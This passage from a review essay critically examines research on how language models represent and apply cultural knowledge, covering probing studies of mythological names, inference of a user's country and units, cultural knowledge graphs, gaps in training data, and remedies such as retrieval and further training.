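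score(Finnish) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The *h*'s are the activations. The *w*'s and *b* are numbers we adjust until the right culture usually gets the highest score. We then test the probe on names we left out of training. The probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it can't do much reasoning of its own. If it succeeds, the information was probably already in the activations in a fairly accessible form.

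Recovering information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A handwriting expert might be able to tell from a doctor's prescription which country she went to school in, but the doctor doesn't use that fact to choose the dose.

### Gods and spirits from ten mythologies

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) uses probes to study why models are worse at naming Finnish or Chinese gods than Greek ones. It takes 27 roles from Stith Thompson's index of folklore motifs, such as the sun god, the smith of the gods and the household spirit. For each role, it lists one name from each of ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. It tests 18 open models in three ways.

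The model read a sentence that gave a name and a role but no culture, in the form "Ilmarinen embodies the role of the smith of the gods," and the probe had to identify the culture from the model's activations for the name. In the selection task, the model received the culture and the role and had to choose among the ten traditions' names for that role. In the production task, it received the same information but had to supply the name without a list of options. The researchers asked in five different wordings and counted the answer as correct if the model was right at least three times.

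| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model selects the name | Model produces the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Guessing would give 10% on the first two tasks. (Llama 3.2 1B did badly at selection partly because it rarely answered with a letter.)

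The researchers then sorted every entry for every model into one of four groups, by whether the probe found the culture and whether the model produced the name.

| | Model produces the right name | Model does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe finds the culture | "Preserved": 5–24% | "Decoding-suppressed": 51–76%, average 65% |
| Probe does not | "Surface luck": at most 6% | "Representationally flat": 10–33%, average 18% |

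The two averages add up to 83%, which implies that the models produced 17% of the names rather than 26%, so the researchers seem to have scored the answers differently here. This doesn't affect the main pattern, because if the probe is right on 79% of entries and the model on 26%, the probe must be right and the model wrong on at least 53%.

"Decoding-suppressed" was the largest group for every model. Chelombitko and her co-authors conclude that models distinguish the cultures internally but lose the distinction when they turn activations into words. If so, training them on more Finnish text would do little to fix most of these failures, and developers should instead improve how models retrieve the knowledge they already have.

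### Recognising a name and recalling it

The conclusion depends on comparing two different tasks. The probe predicts the culture from a name, while the model has to produce the name when given the culture. Many people could guess that Ilmarinen is Finnish but could not name the smith in Finnish mythology, and we wouldn't say that they knew the name and suppressed it.

The selection task has the same problem because it also supplies the name. Each of the ten options comes from a different tradition, so a model asked about the Finnish smith can ignore the role and pick the only Finnish name. A better test would offer Ilmarinen alongside other Finnish figures, such as Ukko, the thunder god, and Tuoni, the lord of the dead.

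The researchers also looked for the name itself, using a "logit lens", which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. If models found the right name and then lost it, we would expect it to appear at some layer. But in most models, the start of the right name was the top prediction for fewer than a quarter of the entries at every layer. The lens is unreliable for early layers, so this doesn't prove that the name was absent, but it doesn't support the idea that the models found it and then lost it.

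Chelombitko and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts about different cultures. Swaps in the last quarter of the layers were the most likely to change which name a model preferred. They treat this as causal evidence for their account. But the last layers determine the next word, so replacing their activations with those from another prompt should produce that prompt's answer.

The wrong answers seem to be guesses, so they don't look like suppression either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If a model had been replacing Finnish gods with Zeus, "Zeus" would presumably have appeared repeatedly in its answers.

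The probe identified the culture 79% of the time on average, but a program that saw only short runs of letters in the names, with no language model involved, did so 60% of the time. The spelling of many names, such as Ninigi-no-Mikoto, indicates their culture. The probe therefore added 19 points on average, and for the smallest Gemma 4 model it did not do significantly better than the letter-based program. The four Gemma 4 models had the lowest probe scores, yet two of them produced the most correct names. If the probe measured the knowledge that a model needs to produce a name, we would expect models with higher probe scores to produce more correct names.

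Some of the models' apparent mistakes may come from errors in the answer key. The key lists Apollo as the Greek sun god, so a model that answers "Helios" gets no credit, although the key accepts Helios for the origin of the sun. For the goddess of love, the Chinese answer is Yue Lao, the Old Man under the Moon. For another role, the key lists a god for Greece (Zeus) and a weapon for India (the vajra), which can't both be right. Such entries make models look worse at producing names than at selecting them, because a model can still select Yue Lao as the only Chinese name among the ten options. The researchers report that nearly half of the wrong selections for Roman entries were the Greek counterpart, which they interpret as a collapse onto the dominant tradition. But the key gives the same name for the Greek and Roman traditions in at least five roles, so some of those selections may not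 be mistakes.

The models may still have had unused knowledge. The larger ones can clearly identify which tradition a name belongs to and often can't produce the name when asked. But the evidence fits ordinary difficulty with recall at least as well as it fits suppression.

The results also may not apply to the best models. The largest models tested had about 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and within each family, the larger models produced more names. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. Names are a very small part of a cosmology, and a model that correctly names Tuoni might still lack any knowledge of how Finns thought the living should treat the dead.

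### Asking in two languages

The same study's comparison of languages is better evidence of unused knowledge. The models received each question in English and in a living language associated with the tradition, such as Modern Greek for Greek myth or Arabic for Egyptian myth. On average, they got 23% of names right in English and 19% in the other languages, but the difference varied by tradition. English was ahead by 24 points for Greek myth and 18 for Egyptian, while Finnish and Chinese were ahead of English by 6 and 7 points for their own traditions.

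Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that models do best in the language in which people mostly write about a tradition. That is plausible for Greek and Egyptian myth, because so much of the scholarship is in English. The Finnish and Chinese advantages are harder to interpret. Nobody speaks the ancient Mesopotamian languages, so for that tradition the researchers compared two sets of English wordings, and even then the scores differed by 4 points. They also translated most of the questions with the help of a language model, and native speakers had not checked those translations.

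A model's correct answers in one language only weakly predicted its correct answers in the other. The correlation between two wordings was 0.57 within the same language and 0.29 across languages. Counting a name as correct if the model produced it in either language raised the average from 26% to 34%.

Some of that increase comes from having more attempts. For 12 of the models, the researchers also tried a second set of English wordings. These models recovered 23% of the names with two sets of English questions, and 28% with one English set and one native-language set. So changing the language also helped models recover names they would otherwise have missed.

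This is less useful as a remedy than it sounds, because the researchers had an answer key and could count whichever answer was correct. Someone who asks about the Finnish smith in English and in Finnish and gets two different names still has to decide which to believe, though the disagreement would at least be a warning.

### Inferring a country and then ignoring it

To use a cultural clue, a reader often has to work out whose custom is relevant and then apply that custom. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested these steps separately with a dataset called CAPRI.

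In one of the dataset's conversations, a customer sends a chatbot a picture of a thermometer with both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. He gives his name as Antoine and his phone number as 06 12 34 56 78, in the French format, and later asks what temperature the thermometer shows. A helpful reply would use Celsius. Other versions of the conversation have an American or Chinese name and number, and the dataset covers ten countries in all. Besides temperature, the questions ask about distance, speed, room size and price. The researchers scored only the unit or currency, so misreading the thermometer didn't affect the score.

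They expressed the ideal behaviour as a formula. If *X* is the conversation, *B* is the user's background and *y* is the answer, then

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

where the sum runs over all possible backgrounds. In other words, the model should consider what it would say to a user from each country and weight each answer by how likely the user is to come from there.

Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that the user is French and a 10% chance that he is American. (These numbers are invented.) It would quote a price in euros 98% of the time to a French user and 2% of the time to an American. The probability of euros should then be

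0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884

If it actually quotes euros only half the time, it isn't combining the two things it knows.

With no clues, the models could not name the country, but they chose the right unit roughly 30–60% of the time by default. They named the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. When the user said which country he was from, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

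The failure is striking because the prompt instructed the models to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background, and people could do the task. When people who had lived in the countries concerned played the chatbot, they chose the right unit 91% of the time, but only 75% of the time on American conversations included as a check.

Letting the models reason before they answered helped. Telling them to infer the user's background first helped more, and in the best models it brought accuracy on units up to the level of accuracy on countries. With these instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost no gap between the two after a single clue, and Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B came close. The smaller models still had a considerable gap, and their written reasoning suggests that they often failed to use the country to choose the unit. The smallest Gemma 4 model explicitly used the country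 in 3% of cases, compared with 93% for the largest.

CAPRI provides better evidence than the mythology study does that models fail to use what they know, because changing the instructions was enough to produce the right answer. However, the knowledge it involves is very simple. Every country's units are publicly documented, and a model doesn't have to interpret anything once it has identified the country.

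The researchers also tried questions without a right answer, such as whether a clock in a picture shows "afternoon" or "evening". The models' answers shifted as clues accumulated. A closer look at Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed that it was reacting mostly to the presence of a clue, not to the country the clue suggested. The first clue changed some of its answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries.

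Researchers could try stepwise prompting on richer material, such as the Taiwanese children's pig game. GPT-3.5 called the game cruel, but Xu and Hernandez did not ask it about the festival the children were imitating. Researchers could first ask a model where the scene takes place and what people there do with pigs at festivals, then ask what the children are playing. If the model described the festival correctly but still called the game cruel, it would have failed to connect the two.

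### Extracting customs from a model

Another approach is to have a model write out its background knowledge so that people can inspect it. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, did this with GPT-4o for everyday life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They covered 65 topics, including weddings, breakfast and funerals. For each one, they asked GPT-4o for statements about what people do, what they need to do beforehand, what they do next and how others respond. They then had it fill in the steps between two actions and continue from the last one. The resulting "cultural commonsense knowledge graph" links about 54,000 statements into chains.

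The chains matter because much implicit knowledge is about the order of events. A story might mention a marriage proposal and then the wedding, leaving readers to supply what normally happens in between.

Two native speakers from each country judged whether each sampled statement was correct and whether it was specific to the country or would be true almost anywhere.

| | Correct (English) | Correct (local language) | Specific (English) | Specific (local language) |
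| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 87% | 85% | 81% | 59% |
| Egypt | 89% | 83% | 57% | 13% |
| Japan | 88% | 83% | 73% | 56% |
| Indonesia | 81% | 71% | 40% | 42% |

The researchers had expected the local language to work better, but they conclude that GPT-4o represents most of these cultures more effectively in English. The evidence for this is mixed, since the differences in correctness are mostly small and the Japanese chains were more coherent in Japanese. The figure for Arabic is low because most of the statements weren't distinctively Egyptian, although 83% of them were correct. A rater might reasonably reject a custom that Egyptians share with other Arabs.

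Reporting bias may explain part of the pattern. People who write about Egypt in English often write for outsiders, so they point out distinctive details that Egyptians writing for each other in Arabic can leave out. This could also explain why models described customs better in English but followed *taarof* better in Persian, since writing for outsiders explains a custom, while insiders' writing shows people practising it.

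*AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, where Tonga works, calls such archives unreliable because their contents depend on uneven training data and dominant languages. A model will also usually produce a fluent list of customs whether or not it has learned any, whereas an archivist who has no documents on a subject can say so. Native speakers can catch a model's mistakes about breakfast in Indonesia, but there may be nobody to check what it says about a ritual that only a few elders remember.

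Giving smaller models statements or chains from the graph had modest effects. On a test of Indonesian customs, scores rose by about one point on average. On a test of Arab customs, only statements in Arabic raised the average score, by 0.4 points, though Qwen2.5 7B improved from 49% to 60%.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores by about four points on each test, which seems to contradict CAPRI. Tonga and colleagues suggest that cultural common sense is more intuitive than logical. It seems more likely that reasoning disrupted how these small models gave their answers, because on the Arab test three models that had scored between 49% and 57% all fell to about 34%, which is what guessing among three options would give. The tasks also differ, in that CAPRI requires a model to combine two facts, and putting them in order helps with that. If a question depends on a single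 custom, a model that doesn't know the custom can't work it out by thinking longer.

Some failures may come from a model mixing cultures together. Chelombitko and colleagues describe CultureScope, a 2025 method by Haeun Yu and others, which inserts a model's activations into another prompt to draw out the cultural knowledge in them. It then scores how much the model's representation of a less documented culture is mixed with that of a dominant one. Yu and her co-authors found less mixing for the least documented cultures, apparently because the models had too little information about them to mix. A wrong answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has knowledge it failed to use. If the training text contains little about a culture, there may be nothing for a better prompt to draw out.

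### From "not expressed" to "not recoverable"

Because their models coded rituals badly, Goodall and colleagues suggested that the background to rituals may not be recoverable from patterns in language. They had prompted the models in English, asking directly for a code and allowing no explanation. CAPRI shows that models can fail under similar conditions even when they have all the knowledge they need. The low scores therefore don't establish that the models lacked the background, let alone that text lacks it.

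A fairer test would ask a model to identify the people in each excerpt and describe what it knows about their rituals before it codes anything. Higher scores would show that it had relevant knowledge it wasn't using. If the scores stayed the same, the model might lack the knowledge or might need a different prompt, and no number of failed prompts could prove that the knowledge was missing.

However, these studies don't refute the strong claim either, because every fact that the researchers drew out of a model was probably in print. Reference books give the colour of Japanese pumpkins and the currency of France, and the mythology dataset includes a source for every name.

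To test the strong claim, researchers could apply the same methods to background that nobody has written down. Suppose a model were trained on letters from the community that avoids naming the recently dead. Researchers could use a probe to check whether the model's activations distinguish people who died recently from those who died long ago. They could also check whether the model avoids the right names when it writes a letter, and whether it can state the rule when asked. A model that followed the rule but couldn't state it would, like Polanyi's cyclist, have recovered unwritten knowledge without being able to express it.

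Only someone who already knows the rule could label the examples for the probe and mark the letters. Members of a living community could do this. If the last people who knew the rule have died, a model might still have learned it from their letters, but researchers would have no independent way to check.

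## Why are some cultures read better than others, and does supplying background help?

A better prompt can draw out only what a model has learned, and models learn far more about some cultures than others. Their accuracy in coding rituals, for example, varied by region. A model may do badly on a culture because little text describes it, because outsiders wrote most of that text, or because people pass the knowledge on orally or in secret and nobody has published it. These causes need different remedies. Adding more outsiders' accounts would not correct outsiders' mistakes, and some communities do not want anyone to supply their unpublished knowledge.

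### Too little text

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tried to measure how much training text concerns culture. They used a language model to search 5.6 million items from public datasets for cultural content, such as holidays and social norms. It found this content in 65% of the web documents used in the first stage of training, 12% of a collection of instructions that teach models to act as assistants, and under 1% of a collection of reasoning problems, most of them mathematical.

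Sahu and colleagues argue that later training displaces culture. But they tagged whole web documents and only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long web page is more likely to mention something like Christmas in passing. Training on algebra also doesn't necessarily erase what a model has already learned about Diwali, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge later training overwrites.

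In their Spanish web documents, 32% of the cultural items with a location were about Spain and 13% were about Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. In their Amharic documents, 73% were about Ethiopia. Places that few people write about also tend to have languages with little text, which makes their customs even harder for models to learn.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, so the divide is not simply between the West and everywhere else. GPT-4 scored nearly 80% on questions about the United States, China and India. But a country's score is weak evidence of how well a model knows the peoples within it, since a model could know a lot about Zambian football and nothing about the Ndembu milk tree.

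Even a people of tens of millions can be poorly covered. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared models' multiple-choice and open answers to the same 59 questions about the Igbo of Nigeria. Models did much better on multiple choice, as one would expect. Most explained Igbo culture about as badly in English as in Igbo, whereas models had shown much more knowledge of *taarof* when the scenes were translated into Persian. The researchers conclude that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language". A test in two languages can't show that, but a lack of text about the culture is a more likely explanation here than it was for *taarof*.

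### Text written by outsiders

Visitors write down what surprises them, so a model trained on their accounts may be more accurate about a people's festivals than about what they eat for breakfast. It may also reproduce the visitors' point of view.

Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) tested for this point of view in *InsideOut*, using 4,000 prompts that asked models to write a reporter's interview with a local person in one of ten countries. Another model then judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The five models they tested, GPT-4o and four small open-weight models, wrote as outsiders in 5–21% of the American interviews, 19–51% of the Indian ones and 73–94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Words that distinguished the American scripts included "individualism" and "inclusion", while those for China included "piety" and "lantern".

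We would expect this if models had learned about Papua New Guinea mainly from foreigners, but the study doesn't trace the scripts back to the training text. A model might also treat an English request for an interview "in Papua New Guinea" as a request for something foreigners will read, and a good reporter writing for foreigners would ask questions whose answers locals already know. Wan and colleagues had each model criticise and rewrite its own scripts, which reduced the gap between the United States and the other countries by an average of 61%. The rewriting added no information about any country, so the models evidently didn't need more information to adopt a more local tone.

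The aspects of a culture that outsiders emphasise may matter more than their tone. Kumbale, Dixit and Dev (2026) asked people in nine countries what was important in their own culture and compared the answers with what models emphasise. Their results suggest that models may favour the cultural markers a tourist would notice. A model could, for example, describe a ritual's costumes accurately but miss a dispute over who may wear them.

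Ethnography is an awkward case because its writer is usually an outsider who has spent years asking insiders what things mean. Turner's account of the milk tree includes the women's explanations as well as conflicts they didn't mention. Insiders' writing would therefore be valuable as a supplement to such accounts rather than a replacement.

### Knowledge that never reaches print

Some cultural knowledge is missing from written text because people pass it on by talking. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) notes that much of the knowledge of India's indigenous communities is mostly spoken, and that mainstream AI systems leave it out. Recording and transcribing stories could make some of it available to models, but a transcript would still lose whatever depends on who is telling the story and to whom.

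Communities have also described what models get wrong about material that exists in writing. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawaiʻi, cites models that mistranslate *moʻolelo*, the stories and histories through which Hawaiians pass on knowledge, and leave out the *ʻokina*, a consonant of the Hawaiian alphabet. It points out that people who check models without knowing the culture often miss such harms. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), a study of *kumu*, or teachers, in Hawaiian schools, argues that Indigenous communities must help create any AI tools meant for them, and that those tools must respect how the communities make decisions.

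This demand is usually called data sovereignty, a community's right to control data about itself. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Language Preservation* (2025) reports the view of Peter-Lucas Jones, head of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, that Indigenous communities must govern their own digital data. It also warns against releasing language material openly without a community's consent, even to preserve the language. For the Inuit partners of *IKTRACE* (2026), a project that identifies Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, sovereignty covers knowledge as well as language, and includes control over how writers portray the community.

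Missing knowledge is not always a defect. Some ritual knowledge belongs only to initiates, or only to men or to women, and the restriction is part of its meaning. Publication doesn't remove that restriction. In 1976, a court in Australia's Northern Territory stopped sales of *Nomads of the Australian Desert* in the territory. In the book, the anthropologist Charles Mountford had revealed secrets that Pitjantjatjara men told him in confidence. A model that had learned from the book could explain those rituals correctly, but doing so would repeat the disclosure that the men went to court to prevent.

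Knowledge that a community keeps secret would be ideal for testing the strong claim, but publishing an answer key would put the secrets into the next model's training text. The community would have to choose the questions and perhaps mark the answers.

### Do models know which cultures resemble each other?

A reader with little information about one people can often learn something from their neighbours. If three villages on a river leave food for its spirits, the fourth may well do the same. Making this inference requires knowing which customs neighbours tend to share. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a 2026 conference paper, set out to test whether models know this. It draws on Saha and colleagues' proposal that models need to be aware of how practices vary, as well as know facts about each culture.

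MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes how researchers asked a model the same question about 170 countries for each of nine subjects, such as religion, holidays and currency. They recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer, then compared these probabilities for each pair of countries to make a table of which countries the model treats as similar.

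Two numbers summarise the table. The "effective rank" counts how many distinct patterns it contains. If all 170 countries had the same probabilities, it would be 1, and if no two countries had any answer in common, it would be 170. The "spectral gap ratio" is high when countries broadly agree and low when they don't. Together, the numbers distinguish four cases:

| Subject | Distinct patterns | How countries should compare |
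| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | Few | Similar almost everywhere |
| Religion | Few | Similar within separate blocks |
| Food | Many | Different, but with shared staples and regional clusters |
| Currency | Many | Little overlap |

All eight models grouped food with currency, as if each country's cooking were entirely separate from its neighbours'. The models were open-weight and had up to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama outperformed the 70-billion one, and Gemma's 2-billion and 9-billion versions scored about the same.

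The human comparison is weaker than this result suggests. Eighty people from 16 regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They also put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, and placed only convenience foods near the common end. This ranking can't show whether the varying answers form clusters. The researchers' claim that food should form clusters is plausible, but it comes from their own analysis of the subject. The result may also depend on how the list of answers handles names. If the list counts *plov* and *pilaf* as unrelated dishes, a model that correctly links them could still appear to lack cultural knowledge.

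A second experiment tested whether the measure predicts anything useful. In 1,200 conversations, six models recommended recipes to GPT-4o, which played users with breakfast habits taken from ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the measure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes than Gemma, which had done well on older tests of factual knowledge. Six models are too few to establish a general rule. Seven of the volunteers also rated some of the conversations, and they found the recipes repetitive and shallow.

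*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) supports the main finding with a different method. When people adapt a dish to another country's cooking, they change it more if the two cultures are further apart, but the models' adaptations did not follow this pattern. For rituals, a model with this weakness might fail to use a neighbouring people's customs as a clue, or it might borrow customs from a people who have little in common with the one in the text.

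### Names and wording can pass for understanding

Coverage is also hard to measure because superficial details can make a text look culturally informed. If a model writes a story in Chinese about Grandma Li going to a temple, readers may think it knows about China, even though the plot could take place anywhere.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, tried to separate such cues from content. They collected 89,253 outputs from 12 models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, in English, French and Chinese. Some were one-word completions, and the rest were stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations. The stories and reports yielded 4,562 "cultural markers", such as *croissant*, Thanksgiving and the abacus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each marker was to English-, French- and Chinese-speaking settings. On average, markers were rated most relevant to the setting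 that matched the output's language, which looks like evidence of cultural grounding.

The researchers then trained a classifier to guess which language each marker came from. To remove clues, they first translated the markers into English, which removed the original wording, and then replaced names with the word "entity", which removed most of the people, places and institutions.

| What the classifier saw | Correct language |
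| --- | --- |
| Original marker | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| Translation with names masked | 55.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The first drop is unsurprising, because Chinese characters are easy to tell from French. The second shows how much the results depended on names. The mythology study had the same problem, since a program that saw only sequences of letters could often identify a god's culture.

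But the masking also removed some real content. The software treated festivals, laws and works of art as names, so "Mid-Autumn Festival" could become "entity", even though choosing the right festival for a scene takes cultural knowledge. The remaining 55.8% therefore shows that some difference between the languages persisted under a severe control, but it doesn't measure how much the models understood. The markers behind this result also came from only 6.6% of the stories and reports.

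A control can also remove too little. In another test, a classifier had to tell whether a story's main character was male or female after the researchers deleted names and words such as "she". In English, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634, where 0.5 is chance. In French, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.994, because the endings of other words still revealed the character's gender.

Feng and colleagues studied what models write, but similar controls would suit tests of how they read. Researchers could take a passage about a ritual, replace the people's name and any foreign terms with plain descriptions, and check whether the model still interprets it the same way. If it doesn't, the model probably recognised the people and recalled what others had written about them. Researchers could also set a custom in a country where nobody practises it. A model that relies on the country's name will substitute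 something more typical of that country instead of following the custom as described.

### Supplying the background

If a model lacks cultural background, the simplest remedy is to supply that background in the prompt. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* with a benchmark called SAGE. It has 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish, based on about 210 concepts such as the Chinese *yuan*, which has no exact Spanish equivalent ("destiny" is close but misleading). Each question describes a scene, such as a misunderstanding at a wedding or an art exhibition, without naming the concept, and the model must work out which cultural difference is involved.

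Each model answered with no background, with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. These are average scores for four of the seven models on the Chinese questions:

| Model | No background | Definition | Detailed explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
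| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

In Spanish, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.40 without background to 0.75 with a definition and 0.81 with an explanation. One small model averaged only 0.04 in Chinese without background, though guessing on the true-or-false questions alone should earn about 0.10. It probably often failed to answer in the required form, which counted as wrong. Some of the small models' gains with background may therefore come from answering in the required form more often.

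Guo and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that models do best on concrete matters, such as institutions, and worst on values and symbols. Averaged over all seven models and both languages, the highest scores were for modern life and its institutions (0.28) and for social order (0.26). But everyday practices such as food and clothing, which are also concrete, tied with cosmology for the lowest score (0.22). GPT-4o did slightly better on cosmology than on everyday practices in both languages. These results weaken the suggestion that cosmology is what models fail to grasp when they read about rituals, although SAGE's questions are about large literate traditions whose cosmologies are extensively documented.

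The gains from added background are large, but the reason for them is less clear. Guo and colleagues infer that the models often had the knowledge and failed to apply it. The experiment can't show this, because a definition might remind a model of something it knows or tell it something new. When Veselovsky and colleagues named a country in the prompt, they added no facts about its customs, so the improvement had to come from what the model already knew. A definition of *yuan* does add facts, and the detailed explanations also applied the concept to the scene in question, which may have come close to giving the answer.

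Naming the concept without defining it, or defining an invented concept, would help to separate the two possibilities. If a model applied an invented custom just as well as a real one, that would show it can use a definition it is given, which is useful but different from knowing a culture.

Success with added background therefore shows that a model can use cultural knowledge it is given. It doesn't show that the model could recover that knowledge from a text that leaves it out, so it isn't evidence against the strong claim. It does count against the more extreme view that only someone who has lived among a people can make sense of their behaviour, even with an explanation. It also suggests that anyone coding rituals could help the model by giving it the ethnography's chapter on religion along with the excerpt.

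How much background to give may depend on the model. The 2025 benchmark *CultureScope*, which is separate from the probing method of the same name, found that models improved only when given enough relevant information, and that the amount needed varied.

### Web search and further training

Retrieval automates the work of finding background by searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared searching a database they had assembled from four cultural datasets with searching Google. They tested the database with three small models and web search with only one of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

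Web search helped Gemini with facts, raising its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. Without help, Gemini chose Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team. The correct answer was "coffee", which refers to the football club Ethiopian Coffee. The database also led to the right answer in some versions, although none of the documents it returned mentioned the club. A general text about sport in Ethiopia may have steered the model away from foreign teams by reminding it of what it already knew about local ones.

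However, search made stereotyping worse. Questions in one test describe someone, for example as "a fighter", and ask which of four nationalities the person has. The correct answer is that one can't tell. Gemini usually gave that answer without search, but with web search it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. Many web pages repeat stereotypes, and a model that treats retrieved text as evidence will sometimes repeat them too.

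Retrieval also did not clearly improve what Gemini wrote. Ninety people, nine from each of ten countries, rated stories set in their own country for cultural awareness, and neither the database nor web search made a significant difference. Some stories became more specific, with named Mexican dishes and games in place of generic ones, but web search sometimes led Gemini to summarise what it had found instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. These results fit the researchers' distinction between knowing facts about a culture and writing like someone immersed in it. The researchers did not test whether retrieval improves the interpretation of a text.

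Further training is the other common remedy, and carefully chosen examples seem to teach a custom much better than examples filtered from a general dataset. Sahu and colleagues took Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it further on the 15% of a general instruction dataset that they had tagged as cultural. Its score for judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country rose by only 0.2 points, while its score on everyday cultural facts fell by 0.8 and its mathematics score fell by 5. By contrast, Llama 3 8B more than doubled its score on *taarof* after training on examples of that one custom.

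The researchers had more success when they kept the whole dataset and labelled each example with its region, subject and type of culture. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised scores by 8 points on social norms and 6 on a test of social bias, so training with cultural data doesn't necessarily make a model more prone to stereotypes. The score on everyday facts fell by 1 point. The labels added almost no information about any culture, so they probably worked by helping the model use what the examples already contained.

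*Fluent but Foreign* (2025), which compares India with the United States, found that even models built for a particular region lack cultural alignment. It recommends testing models with small groups of local people as well as large surveys, and having communities maintain their own data.

For communities that want to share only some of their knowledge, retrieval has an advantage over training that the test scores don't capture. An archive can show a document to one user and withhold it from another, or remove it if the elders change their minds. There is no reliable way to remove a document's content from a model that has been trained on it.
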